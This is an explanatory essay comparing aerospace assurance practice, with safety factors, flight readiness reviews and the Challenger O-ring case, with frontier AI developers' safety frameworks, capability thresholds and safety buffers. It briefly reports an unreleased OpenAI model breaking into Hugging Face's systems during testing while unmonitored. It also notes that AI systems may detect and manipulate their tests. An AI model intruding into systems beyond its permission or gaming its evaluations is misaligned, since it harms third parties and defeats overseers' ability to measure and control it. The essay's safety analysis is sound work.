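# Aerospace and Defense Safety Practices in Frontier AI

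## What aerospace safety practice rests on, and what AI developers have taken from it

Aerospace safety practice is the set of methods that engineers, operators and regulators use to decide whether an aircraft, spacecraft or weapon is safe enough to use. It developed over about a century, often in response to crashes. It covers design (how strong to build a wing), testing (how to show that the wing is that strong) and authority (who may approve the result, and who may refuse to). Engineers call this work assurance, which means producing grounds for confidence in a system before lives depend on it.

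Since 2023, the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, have been writing their own assurance rules, mainly in published safety frameworks. These describe how a developer tests its models for severe risks and what it does about them. Terms such as defense in depth, residual risk and safety case appear in the frameworks and in related research, and most of the vocabulary will be familiar to readers who know aviation or spaceflight. How much of the practice developers have adopted along with the terms depends partly on what supported that practice in aerospace.

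### Five supports

Aerospace assurance depends on measurable loads and materials, a function specified in advance, and failure data from parts and earlier vehicles. It also depends on a customer who pays for the checking and an authority that can refuse permission to fly.

An aluminum alloy behaves the same whether or not anyone is testing it, and laboratories measure its strength by pulling apart many samples from many production batches. For a part whose failure alone could bring down an airliner, the designer may count only on a strength that, with 95 percent confidence, at least 99 percent of the material will exceed.

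A specification defines what a tester should look for. US rules for airliners require the stall warning to begin at a speed at least five knots or 5 percent above the stall speed, whichever is greater. The system's builders know beforehand what it is for, and a test pilot can slow the aircraft down to see whether it works.

Failure data come from vehicles already in service. A twin-engined airliner that loses an engine over an ocean has to reach land on the other one, so regulators limit how far from an airport it may fly. Under one long-standing route to approval, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows up to three hours' flying on one engine if airlines worldwide have reported no more than one in-flight shutdown per 50,000 engine-hours for that type of engine.

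Aerospace safety also depends on someone paying for inspection. Governments buy most weapons and many spacecraft, and they pay for inspection along with the hardware. The Pentagon's Defense Contract Management Agency stations staff inside contractors' factories to oversee the work as it happens. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, presents this practice as an example for AI.

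Aerospace safety rests partly on the power to stop aircraft from flying, which is the part the public sees most often. In March 2019, after two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX had killed 346 people, the FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months. The FAA had certified it two years earlier, leaving much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. Regulators in China and Europe grounded it before the FAA did, which shows that a regulator can have all the legal power it needs and still recognize too late that it should act.

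AI developers have these supports in weaker form or not at all. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, acknowledges several of the gaps in a report on safety frameworks. A nuclear plant has a defined use, while a frontier model is a general-purpose technology. Nuclear engineers can often estimate risk from how frequently components have failed, but AI developers rely more on qualitative judgment, and any numbers they give often come from consulting experts. Aviation mostly guards against accidents, while AI developers must also guard against people who want to do harm and will search for weaknesses to exploit.

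Specification and measurement each pose a further difficulty for frontier AI. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that safety standards start from a system's intended use, but argue that risk managers for frontier models must also consider foreseeable misuse, which most organizations do not list systematically. Unlike aluminum samples, AI systems may also increasingly be able to detect and manipulate testing, as Anthropic warns in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

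### How a safety framework works

A framework starts with a threat scenario, a plausible path from a model to a disaster. Analysts may begin with the disaster, such as an attack with a biological weapon, and ask what an attacker would need and which of those things a model could supply. Or they may begin with models' capabilities and ask how someone could misuse them. The Frontier Model Forum recommends doing both.

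The developer uses the scenario to set a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and deploy them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels in each field of risk. A "High" model significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, while a "Critical" model opens a new route with no ready precedent. The framework requires safeguards before release for a High model, and also during development for a Critical one, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

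Developers then test the model by asking it questions written by biologists, setting it hacking tasks, or running uplift trials, which measure how much better novices do with the model's help. The results depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. If testers make little effort, the results show only the least the model can do, but people making safety decisions need to know the most a determined user could get it to do.

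If the model has reached the threshold, the developer adds safeguards (measures that lower the chance or severity of harm). For the weapons threshold above, Anthropic lists classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, access controls for trusted users who are exempt from those classifiers, rewards for outsiders who find ways around the protections, and security against theft.

The last step is a decision about residual risk, the risk that remains after the safeguards are in place. The frameworks are vaguest at this step. OpenAI asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compared the frameworks of five companies with international risk management standards and found that developers often don't explain why they chose a threshold or how a test result translates into the severity and likelihood of harm.

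Developers also disagree about the baseline for measuring risk. A company can use a fixed baseline, such as the world in 2023, or count only the marginal risk that its model adds to what other models and tools already make possible. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that the marginal method can lead to "risk creep", in which each release adds a little risk and none exceeds the threshold by itself, but the total keeps rising. A company that keeps to a fixed baseline, however, may fall behind rivals with weaker safeguards.

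### From the first frameworks to the EU Code

The research organization METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy on September 19 of that year. OpenAI followed in December with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped develop the idea with METR, one goal was to create "forcing functions". If a company has declared that it is unsafe to train a model with a certain ability before certain protections exist, it has a reason to build those protections in time.

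In May 2024, at the AI Seoul Summit, a meeting of governments and AI companies, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve published policies as of December 2025, ten months after the deadline. METR's undated index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signatories without a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI.

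The published policies also differ in how much of the sequence they contain. By METR's count, all twelve describe safeguards for released models, nine set capability thresholds, eight give conditions for halting development, and seven commit the developer to eliciting a model's full capabilities. The other five omit elicitation, which the rest of the sequence depends on.

Governments then began to write the scheme into rules. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories define measurable tiers of risk based on model capabilities, include at least one tier that the model has not reached, and allow a safety margin. California's Senate Bill 53, also from 2025, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework, though they still choose most of its content.

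Anthropic has loosened an important voluntary commitment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risk below acceptable levels. The company dropped the unconditional form of that commitment in version 3.0, in February 2026. It now argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. It separates its own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It still commits to delaying a highly capable model in some circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, analysts at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) thought it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that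 a company would not follow in practice, but they worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse.

### Borrowing, shared ancestry and resemblance

Similarities between AI and aerospace practices fall into three categories, each requiring different evidence. A similarity is a documented borrowing if the people who wrote or proposed the AI practice named aerospace as their source. It reflects shared ancestry if both fields drew on an older idea or on a third field. It is a mere resemblance if no document or history connects the two practices.

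The clearest documented borrowing in the early frameworks came from biosafety, not aerospace. Anthropic loosely modeled its AI Safety Levels on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for handling dangerous pathogens. Each biosafety level lists the cabinets, air filters and entry rules required for a given level of danger, and Anthropic's early levels likewise listed specific controls. Anthropic now uses the levels only to describe protections already in place. It found such lists "overly rigid" for future models, and prefers to specify what a developer must argue without prescribing how.

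Defense in depth means arranging several protective layers so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. Aerospace is one of several fields that use it. Armies practiced it before there were aircraft, and nuclear engineers made it a principle of reactor design. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes the company's version as stacking interventions "to create safety through redundancy". An engineer could have learned that from any of these fields, so the phrase alone doesn't show that OpenAI took the idea from aviation.

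The similarities between AI developers' safety practices and those of aerospace are easiest to see in procedure. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. This structure would be familiar to a spaceflight engineer. But many organizations hold a review before a high-stakes, irreversible step, so without a document linking the two reviews, the similarity is weak evidence that OpenAI's procedure came from aerospace.

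Developers' general statements about their sources vary. In one part of a report, the Frontier Model Forum names nuclear energy, finance and national security as the high-risk sectors whose practices informed the frameworks. Elsewhere in the report it names nuclear energy and aviation, and it traces threat modeling to cybersecurity and national security. Critics doubt that the frameworks drew heavily on other industries. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) observed in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* that the companies' frameworks generally do not build on or cite the risk management literature. Both accounts can be true, because a company can take the general idea of tiers and triggers from older industries without adopting their methods. The gaps that Ziosi and colleagues found in the frameworks fit that reading.

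Campos and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, proposed borrowing the methods as well, with aviation and nuclear power as their models. In their scheme, the developer first sets a risk tolerance, the amount of risk it will not exceed, ideally expressed as probability times severity per unit of time. The developer then translates the tolerance into a key risk indicator, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks, and a key control indicator, such as how often containment measures succeed. Any two of the tolerance, the risk indicator and the control indicator determine the third. As an invented example, suppose the tolerance is a 1 percent chance per year of some disaster, and a model with a given score would raise the chance to 4 percent without safeguards. The safeguards must then remove at least three-quarters of the risk, and if they cannot, the developer must stop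 development until they can.

The arithmetic is sound, but the 4 percent is hard to establish. Campos and colleagues suggest surveying experts and grounding their estimates in measurements where possible. For instance, a panel might judge which task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's odds of getting malware into an S&P 500 company by ten percentage points. An engine shutdown rate is based on actual shutdowns, while the panel would be giving an opinion about events that mostly have not happened, and a precise formula does not make that opinion more reliable. The proposal still has an advantage over present practice, because outsiders can dispute a stated tolerance. Its designers would prefer that regulators set the tolerance, as the FAA does in aviation, and they found in early 2025 that no AI developer had explicitly set one for itself.

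*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, the proposal that cites the Pentagon's factory inspectors, borrows the most openly. Under it, US agencies would set hazard levels for AI modeled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and on biosafety levels, and federal examiners would work inside the companies. The proposal would provide an authority and a common scale, but it could not provide the failure data.

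### Four questions for every case

Practices as different as a wing test and a board vote can be compared by asking what each one measures, what evidence it relies on, who decides, and what happens when the decision is no.

Airlines and manufacturers measure how often airliner engines shut down in flight, using the record of the world fleet. The FAA uses this rate to decide which routes an airliner may fly over the ocean. If the rate is too high, the aircraft must take a longer route that stays closer to airports.

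The same questions can be asked of a safety framework, as OpenAI's handling of its model Astra in 2026 shows. The ability at issue was finding new security holes in a wide range of well-defended systems and working out attacks on them without human direction, given suitable tools and access. The evidence came from a set of evaluations. On August 18, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) preliminary signs that Astra might meet its Critical threshold, and it paused part of the work. On September 1, it confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was the first of its models to meet the threshold. It released the model two days later and said in its *Safety overview* (2026) that it had significantly strengthened the protections against harmful cyber actions.

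The threshold led OpenAI to slow down and add safeguards, as its framework required. But the company had written the criterion, its own leadership made the decision, and a "no" meant a delay until it had added more protection. The scheme also works only if the developer judges a model's abilities correctly before the safeguards are needed. During testing that summer, another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI was not monitoring that model because it had underestimated the model's abilities.

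## Safety margins below capability thresholds

Engineers build structures stronger than they expect to need because their estimates of loads and materials are never exact. The safety margin is the gap between the worst condition they expect and the point of failure. Some AI developers leave a similar gap, which they usually call a safety buffer, below their capability thresholds so that tests warn them before a model becomes dangerous. Aircraft designers calculate the margin with a formula, and manufacturers can check the result by bending a wing until it breaks.

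### How engineers calculate a margin

The calculation starts with the limit load, the greatest load expected in service. For an airliner's wing, this might come from a violent gust or a hard pull out of a dive. Engineers multiply the limit load by a factor of safety, normally 1.5 for transport aircraft, to get the ultimate load. US rules require the structure to carry the limit load without harmful permanent deformation, and the ultimate load for at least three seconds without breaking.

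The margin of safety compares the ultimate load with the allowable load, which is the load the designer may count on the part to carry:

margin of safety = allowable load / (factor of safety × limit load) − 1

Suppose a wing fitting has a limit load of 100 kilonewtons and an allowable load of 165 kilonewtons. With a factor of safety of 1.5, the ultimate load is 1.5 × 100 = 150 kilonewtons, and the margin is 165/150 − 1 = 0.10, or 10 percent. If the allowable load were only 145 kilonewtons, the margin would be about −0.03, and the engineer would have to thicken the fitting or reduce the load. A margin of zero is acceptable because the factor of safety already provides a 50 percent reserve above the limit load.

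Spacecraft often have smaller safety factors because every extra kilogram of structure takes the place of payload. NASA commonly uses 1.4 for metal structures that it verifies by test, and many uncrewed rockets use 1.25. The fitting above would have a margin of 18 percent with a factor of 1.4 and 32 percent with 1.25, although it would be no stronger. A smaller factor leaves less room for error, so engineers need to know the loads better and test more.

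The safety factor of 1.5 is partly a convention. US authorities settled on it in the 1930s, based largely on experience with aircraft already flying. But manufacturers can test whether a design meets it. In 1995, Boeing bent the wings of a 777 test airframe upward until they broke, at 154 percent of limit load. When Airbus did the same with an A380 in 2006, the wing broke at about 145 percent, slightly short of the required 150 percent, and Airbus reinforced the design. Both companies had predicted where the wing would fail and could compare the prediction with the result.

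### Feynman's objection

NASA also used the language of safety factors where it had no such knowledge. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped past the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets. On a flight a year earlier, gas had eroded one of the rings to a depth of a third of its radius. Engineers had cut into a ring and found that it failed only when the cut was a full radius deep, so officials concluded that they had "a safety factor of three".

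The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, objected to this in an appendix to its report. He compared the ring to a bridge, which has a safety factor of three if it can carry three times its expected load without damage. But if the expected load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the design has failed and there is no safety factor, even though the bridge is still standing. The O-rings were not supposed to erode, so Feynman called the erosion "a clue that something was wrong".

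Officials had measured how much rubber was left after one flight, but they had no limit load because nobody knew how deep the erosion might go on the next. Feynman also examined the mathematical model that NASA used to predict erosion. It relied on a curve fitted to experimental data, but some data points were twice the curve's value and others were half. That scatter alone made it quite possible for erosion to be twice as deep as predicted, even without considering conditions that the model left out.

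### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

The first version of the Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023), published that September, set a numerical buffer measured in effective compute. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. Anthropic defined effective compute as roughly the compute that training the model would have taken without improvements in method. If a developer doubles its compute and better methods make each unit three times as productive, effective compute rises sixfold. Effective compute can't be measured directly, so Anthropic planned to infer it from the model's performance, for example from how well it predicted text it had not seen before.

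Anthropic committed to testing its models every time effective compute grew fourfold, including during training, and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and tools. A model could still pass a dangerous threshold between tests, so the company aimed to design tests that would give a warning while the model was still a factor of six below it.

In an example with invented units, a test triggers at 1 unit of effective compute and the danger begins at 6. In the worst case, a model just below 1 unit passes the test, and the next test comes at just below 4 units, where the model triggers it. The danger is still a factor of 1.5 away, which leaves some room for training to continue while the testers finish their work. Airliners have the same factor of safety, but this is a coincidence, since Anthropic modeled its approach on biosafety.

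Anthropic also decided in advance what it would do if a model triggered a test before the stronger protections were ready. The company would pause training and work out how close the model was to the threshold. If the model was close, training would resume only once the protections were in place. If the model had already passed the threshold, the company would lock down its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and consider deleting them. If the test turned out to be too cautious, with a buffer of more than sixfold, staff could write a new one, but the board had to approve a change to the policy before training continued.

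If Anthropic discovered that a model already on sale could pass the dangerous-capability tests after all, it would stop offering the model to new customers and look for serious risks. It expected that it would rarely have to withdraw a model altogether, "given the safety buffer". That expectation was reasonable only if the buffer was about as large as intended.

Outsiders were unsure which point Anthropic's safety margin should be measured from. One criterion for dangerous autonomy in the company's 2023 policy was a 50 percent success rate on a set of tasks. An Anthropic evaluation report from May 2024 treated that score as a "yellow line", or early warning. An online comment, *My reading of Anthropic's ARA threshold, which nobody has yet contradicted*, read the original text as defining the dangerous level itself, though the commenter assumed that Anthropic had meant a point six times below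 it. If so, the commenter argued, the company needed to amend the policy formally. In the discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commenter who wrote as an Anthropic employee called the "yellow line" only a difference in terminology. An engineering drawing would be ambiguous in the same way if it gave a single load without stating whether it was the limit load or the ultimate load.

### The end of the number

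In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy. According to its change log (Anthropic, 2026), its evaluations in one domain "were not explicitly designed to establish the 6x scaling buffer". Anthropic could not make confident predictions about the buffer with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It thought the risk was minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but said quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

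Some of the evaluations also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models. But any underestimate uses up part of the buffer before further training adds any capability, because the model is already stronger than its score suggests.

The second version of the policy, which took effect the same month, dropped the sixfold figure. Anthropic explained that the science of evaluations was not mature enough for it to predict confidently exactly how large a buffer to require. The company kept the fourfold trigger for testing but lengthened the maximum interval between tests from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led teams to prioritize frequent tests over better ones. It also redefined effective compute in terms of results, so that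 a K-fold increase meant an improvement on relevant tasks equal to what the developer would get by training the earlier model with K times the compute.

Anthropic required its testers to show that a model was unlikely to reach a threshold unless widely accessible techniques for improving finished models advanced surprisingly fast. This requirement took the place of a fixed buffer. The testers also had to forecast informally how much scores would rise before the next round of testing as a result of further training and better elicitation. If they could not make the case, the company would act as though the model had crossed the threshold. Greater uncertainty therefore brings stronger safeguards sooner, which is sensible when nobody can measure the margin.

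The company acted on this principle in May 2025, when it activated its stronger protections. Explaining the 2026 rewrite of the policy, Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in which models had clearly approached thresholds but nobody could establish whether they had passed them. Its models did well on most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that it was high either. In such cases it had put the safeguards in place anyway.

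The 2026 rewrite, which also dropped the pause commitment, relies even less on fixed measurements and more on argument. Anthropic now publishes its reasoning in Risk Reports every three to six months. For the automation of AI research, the company suggests that earlier, more easily measured thresholds with less demanding protections might be useful. These would form a buffer of several steps. The main threshold would still need a clear definition, and Anthropic revised it in both April and July 2026, noting in July that it had "proven difficult to operationalize".

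### Google's alert thresholds

Google DeepMind defines its buffer by the time until the next full assessment. In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, a Critical Capability Level is the least ability a model would need to make a severe harm possible if nobody took precautions. Below it is an alert threshold, which may combine test scores, expert opinion and other evidence. The company uses it to identify models that may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The published framework gives no general figure for the distance between the threshold and the critical level.

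If the rate of progress suggests that the buffer has become too small, Google may test more often or move the alert threshold. An adjustable buffer has an advantage over a fixed multiple, because faster development may require a wider buffer.

Google can also move the alert threshold after a model has reached it. The company first assesses how close the model is to the critical level, with internal and outside experts "as needed", and draws up a response plan. The plan usually centers on safeguards, but if Google judges the risks remain acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may include updating the alert threshold so that the buffer "remains appropriate".

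This provision partly resembles the O-ring case, since in both something reaches a warning point and the people in charge conclude that plenty of room is left. But O-ring erosion was damage that the design did not allow for, while an alert threshold is deliberately set early, and some will turn out to be too early. A company that could never correct a threshold would have to treat every poorly designed test as an emergency. The 2023 Anthropic policy allowed the same correction, but only after board approval and a published revision.

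Whether Google has good reason to move the alert depends on its evidence for calling the model "distant". New experiments showing that the model fails at essential steps in the harmful task would be a good reason, because Google would have learned something about the critical level. If the only evidence is that earlier models with similar scores caused no disaster, the reasoning is much closer to NASA's.

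Google holds that evaluations for misuse need to be more conservative than those for AI research. With misuse, outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out a dangerous ability than the company did in testing. With AI research, Google does not expect other groups to try significantly harder than it does itself, and it can watch whether its own research is speeding up. It can therefore leave a smaller margin for abilities its tests failed to draw out.

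### The margin in the EU Code

Under Measure 4.1 of the AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), signatories must include a safety margin when they compare a risk with their tiers. The margin must suit the risk and allow for uncertainty about the assessment, the safeguards and the source of the risk.

Uncertainty about the source covers changes in the model after the assessment, such as new abilities from better tools. Uncertainty about the assessment covers weak elicitation and the accuracy of similar past assessments. Uncertainty about safeguards covers the possibility that people will get around them, switch them off or subvert them.

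Suppose a developer expects a model to become twice as capable, on some suitable scale, before the next assessment. Suppose also that its past assessments have found as little as two-thirds of a model's true ability, so the real figure can be 1.5 times the measured one. To cover both, it needs a safety factor of 2 × 1.5 = 3, and should act when the measured score reaches a third of the dangerous level. The developer would have to account for unreliable safeguards separately, because they affect how much harm a given ability can do, not the ability itself. It might do this by assuming in its estimate of harm that one safeguard has failed.

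The Code calls for all of this but doesn't specify a number, unit or method. A company could defend a margin of 10 percent or a factor of ten, and the AI Office would have to decide whether it was appropriate. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers often leave out safety margins when they apply their thresholds.

Measure 1.1 of the Code also requires signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range or a probability distribution. The Code's reference to past accuracy is useful because the AI Office can later compare this estimate with the actual date. If a developer's models regularly reach new tiers four months earlier than estimated, its next margin should allow for at least those four months.

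### A margin in time

A developer that tests at intervals needs to know how far a model could advance between tests. METR tracks progress using time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In November, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

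If that rate continues for six months, time horizons grow by a factor of 2 raised to the power 6/3.6, which is about 3.2. A model tested at 27 hours, the highest figure METR gave for public models, would have a successor at about 86 hours by the next test. METR's first estimate of the doubling time, in March 2025, was about seven months, and the slower rate gives very different margins:

| Time between tests | Growth if horizons double every 7 months | Growth if they double every 3.6 months |
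|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 6 months | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 12 months | 3.3-fold | 10-fold |

A developer relying on the older trend might have thought a twofold buffer sufficient for six months, but at the newer rate it would last 3.6 months. Anthropic's sixfold buffer of 2023 applied to effective compute. If it had applied to time horizons instead, it would last a little over nine months at the newer rate.

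Testing also takes time. Anthropic's 2024 policy allowed about a month for a full assessment and a decision, which makes the exposure seven months and the growth about 3.9-fold. A developer that believed danger began at a time horizon of 200 hours would have to set its warning at about 52 hours. If weak elicitation might also hide a third of the model's ability, the warning would have to come at about 35 hours. The developer might also need time to build safeguards, which would require an even earlier warning.

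Some evidence takes longer to gather than such a margin lasts. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out whether its models helped people with biological work. The results were ambiguous, and the company noted that more powerful models are already available by the time such studies finish. The developer then has results for a model that people may no longer be using, and has to guess how far those results apply to the new one.

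Time horizon is only a stand-in for dangerous capability. METR's tasks are largely software tasks, and someone trying to make a biological weapon also needs materials and practical laboratory skill, which may improve at a different rate or hardly at all. Whether a 50 percent success rate is enough also depends on the crime. It might be more than enough for a hacker who can keep trying, but far too low for a step that an attacker can attempt only once. A short task can also be dangerous if it is the step that attackers could not manage before. The calculation is a way to choose a testing interval, and it does not establish 200 hours, or any other time horizon, as the point at which a model becomes able to cause a disaster.

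### Scale, spread and failure point

A wing's safety margin is meaningful because engineers can measure the load on a scale, have measured how much the material's strength varies, and can find the point at which the wing breaks. Safety buffers below AI capability thresholds are weaker in all three respects, though to different degrees.

Effective compute does provide a scale, since six times as much is a definite ratio. But it measures what went into a model, adjusted for training method, and danger need not rise in proportion. A sixfold increase might add little to a model's knowledge of chemistry, or it might enable the model to complete an essential step it previously failed. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advised developers to set thresholds well below the level of human experts, for instance halfway, particularly if they plan to publish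 a model's weights. This is prudent because nearly all safeguards are unreliable, but test scores don't reliably measure that distance. If guessing earns 25 percent on a test and experts earn 75, a model that scores 50 is halfway only on that test, and it could be one release away from expert performance or several.

A scale of probability would be closer to aviation, where the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing must not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. *Responsible Scaling*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), tentatively proposed that one of Anthropic's safety levels begin at a yearly risk, before safeguards, 100 times lower than the next level's. If the upper level began at a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the lower would begin at 1 in a million. This gap is generous and easy to understand, but the developer would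 have to distinguish between those two risks for events that have hardly ever happened, and its estimate could easily be wrong by more than a factor of 100.

The spread is the easiest of these gaps to fill. Developers train and test new models constantly, so they can record how far each model differed from its forecast, how much its performance improved with better elicitation, and how often a second team got a different result. These records would show whether a safety factor of six is larger than the usual error, but not whether six is the right factor.

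The failure point is harder to determine for an AI model. Boeing could break a wing in a hangar, but developers cannot let people attempt real attacks to find the level at which a model becomes dangerous, so they rely on substitutes such as exams, simulated tasks and trials with harmless materials. These tests cannot fully establish a model's limits, and Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that nobody could put a true upper bound on what a generative model can do. The dangerous level can also move while the model stays the same. Better vaccines or repaired software would raise it, and new tools that make the model more useful to an attacker would lower it. Anthropic's 2023 autonomy threshold moved for a different reason. A year later, the company decided that the abilities the threshold described did not call for the stronger protections.

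Defenders of rough buffers can argue that warning time is useful even when its length is uncertain. A developer that waits for proof that a model has crossed a threshold will start building safeguards when it already needs them. A test that triggers early gets that work started sooner, and a buffer half as large as intended still gives more warning than no buffer. With Astra, OpenAI had two weeks between reporting the first signs and confirming them. Aviation's factor of 1.5 began as a rule based on experience, and engineers used it for decades while their knowledge of loads and materials improved.

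This reply is right about when to test and when to start work on safeguards. For those purposes, a rough buffer does little harm if it is too large, mainly causing some delay and extra testing. But the reply does not justify using the buffer as evidence that a model is safe. In 2023 Anthropic expected that it would rarely have to withdraw a model it had underestimated, but this depended on a buffer that it could not confidently measure a year later. Early aircraft engineers could learn from wrecks and broken parts that a factor was too small. An AI developer may not find out that its buffer was too small until someone has used the model to do serious harm, so it has to learn from its forecasting errors instead. Anthropic committed in 2023 to forecast a model's abilities internally before each training run. If developers published such forecasts along with the later results, outsiders could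 see how often and by how much the estimates fell short.

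## Flight readiness reviews and go/no-go decisions

In spaceflight, a go/no-go decision is a choice to proceed or stop, made at a fixed point using criteria written beforehand. NASA makes several before each crewed launch, the first days or weeks ahead and the last in a poll of controllers minutes before liftoff. AI developers face similar choices before they train or release a model. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both decided several times to stop, and their announcements give some idea of why.

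### From certificate to countdown

The sequence starts with the organizations responsible for each element of the mission, such as the rocket, spacecraft, launch pad and control center. Each one certifies in writing that its hardware, software and people are ready. To do so, its managers must show that they have finished the required tests, explained any failures and accounted for differences between the vehicle as designed and as built. The burden of proof is on the people who want to fly, because an element counts as unready until its managers sign for it.

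Senior managers then hold the flight readiness review. The managers of each element present their certification and any related problems. Engineers and safety staff question them, and the chair asks each organization whether it is ready. The review for the first crewed flight of SpaceX's Crew Dragon capsule, in May 2020, took two days and ended five days before the planned launch.

Some work is usually unfinished at this point and goes on a list of open items, each with an owner and a deadline. Suppose a supplier reports just before the review that valves from one batch have cracked. The owner can close the item by replacing the rocket's valve or by showing that it came from a different batch. If neither is possible, the owner can ask for a waiver, a written exemption from a requirement. The waiver gives reasons for thinking the flight is still safe and is signed by an official entitled to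 accept the risk. A waiver can be reasonable because some requirements turn out to be stricter than necessary, but a long run of waivers for the same problem is a sign that something has gone wrong.

A shorter review a day or two before launch confirms that the owners have closed their items. After that, the launch team works from the launch commit criteria, which set limits on pressures, temperatures, voltages, winds and many other conditions. If a reading goes outside its limit, the team calls a hold, which stops the countdown clock while engineers look for the cause. Late in the countdown, the launch director polls the controllers, who each answer "go" or "no go". On the space shuttle, this happened during a planned hold with nine minutes left on the clock. Computers then ran most of the remaining countdown and could stop it automatically. If the team cannot solve a problem before the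 launch window closes, the director scrubs the launch, calling off the attempt for that day.

### A limit for lightning

A rocket and its exhaust plume can trigger lightning in clouds that would not otherwise produce it. Lightning struck Apollo 12 twice in its first minute of flight in 1969. Launch sites therefore use instruments called field mills to measure the electric field near the ground. The published criteria for SpaceX's Falcon 9 require the team to wait 15 minutes before launching if a field mill within five nautical miles of the pad reads more than 1,500 volts per meter in either direction.

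On May 27, 2020, two astronauts sat in Crew Dragon on top of a Falcon 9 while the ground crew loaded fuel. It would have been the first crewed launch to orbit from the United States in almost nine years, and the president had come to Florida to watch. The team scrubbed the launch with about 17 minutes to go because there was too much electric charge in the air. Forecasters expected the weather to clear about ten minutes after the launch time, but the capsule had to leave at one exact moment to meet the International Space Station. The astronauts flew three days later.

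Specialists had set the limits earlier, when no rocket was waiting to launch, so the launch team did not have to argue about whether a reading slightly above a limit was dangerous. They only had to judge whether the instruments were right. Launching that afternoon might have been safe, but anyone who wanted to go ahead would have had to get the rule changed or waived in writing, under their own name.

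### The Challenger teleconference

A written limit protects only against hazards that someone has foreseen. On January 27, 1986, NASA scrubbed the shuttle Challenger's launch because crosswinds at the emergency landing runway exceeded the limit. That evening, NASA managers heard a warning about cold weather, for which they had no adequate limit.

The forecast for the next morning was below freezing. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the shuttle's boosters, feared that the cold would stiffen the rubber O-rings and make them too slow to seal the joints. In a teleconference with NASA managers, they recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, the coldest temperature at which the boosters had flown. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, objected that no launch commit criterion covered joint temperature and that Thiokol was proposing to create one on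 the eve of a launch. The launch did meet the existing criterion for air temperature, which set a minimum of 31°F, because the air was at 36°F at liftoff.

The engineers weakened their case by comparing only the flights with O-ring damage. The worst leak of hot gas past an O-ring had occurred at 53°F, but another flight had leaked at 75°F, which made temperature look less important. The presidential commission that later investigated the accident included the undamaged flights. It found that O-rings had suffered heat damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. The figures were available on the evening of the call, but nobody had compared them this way.

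Thiokol asked for time to confer privately. Jerald Mason, a senior executive, said they had to make a management decision and told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then agreed to recommend a launch without polling the engineers. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, had refused to sign the recommendation, so another manager signed it and faxed it from Utah.

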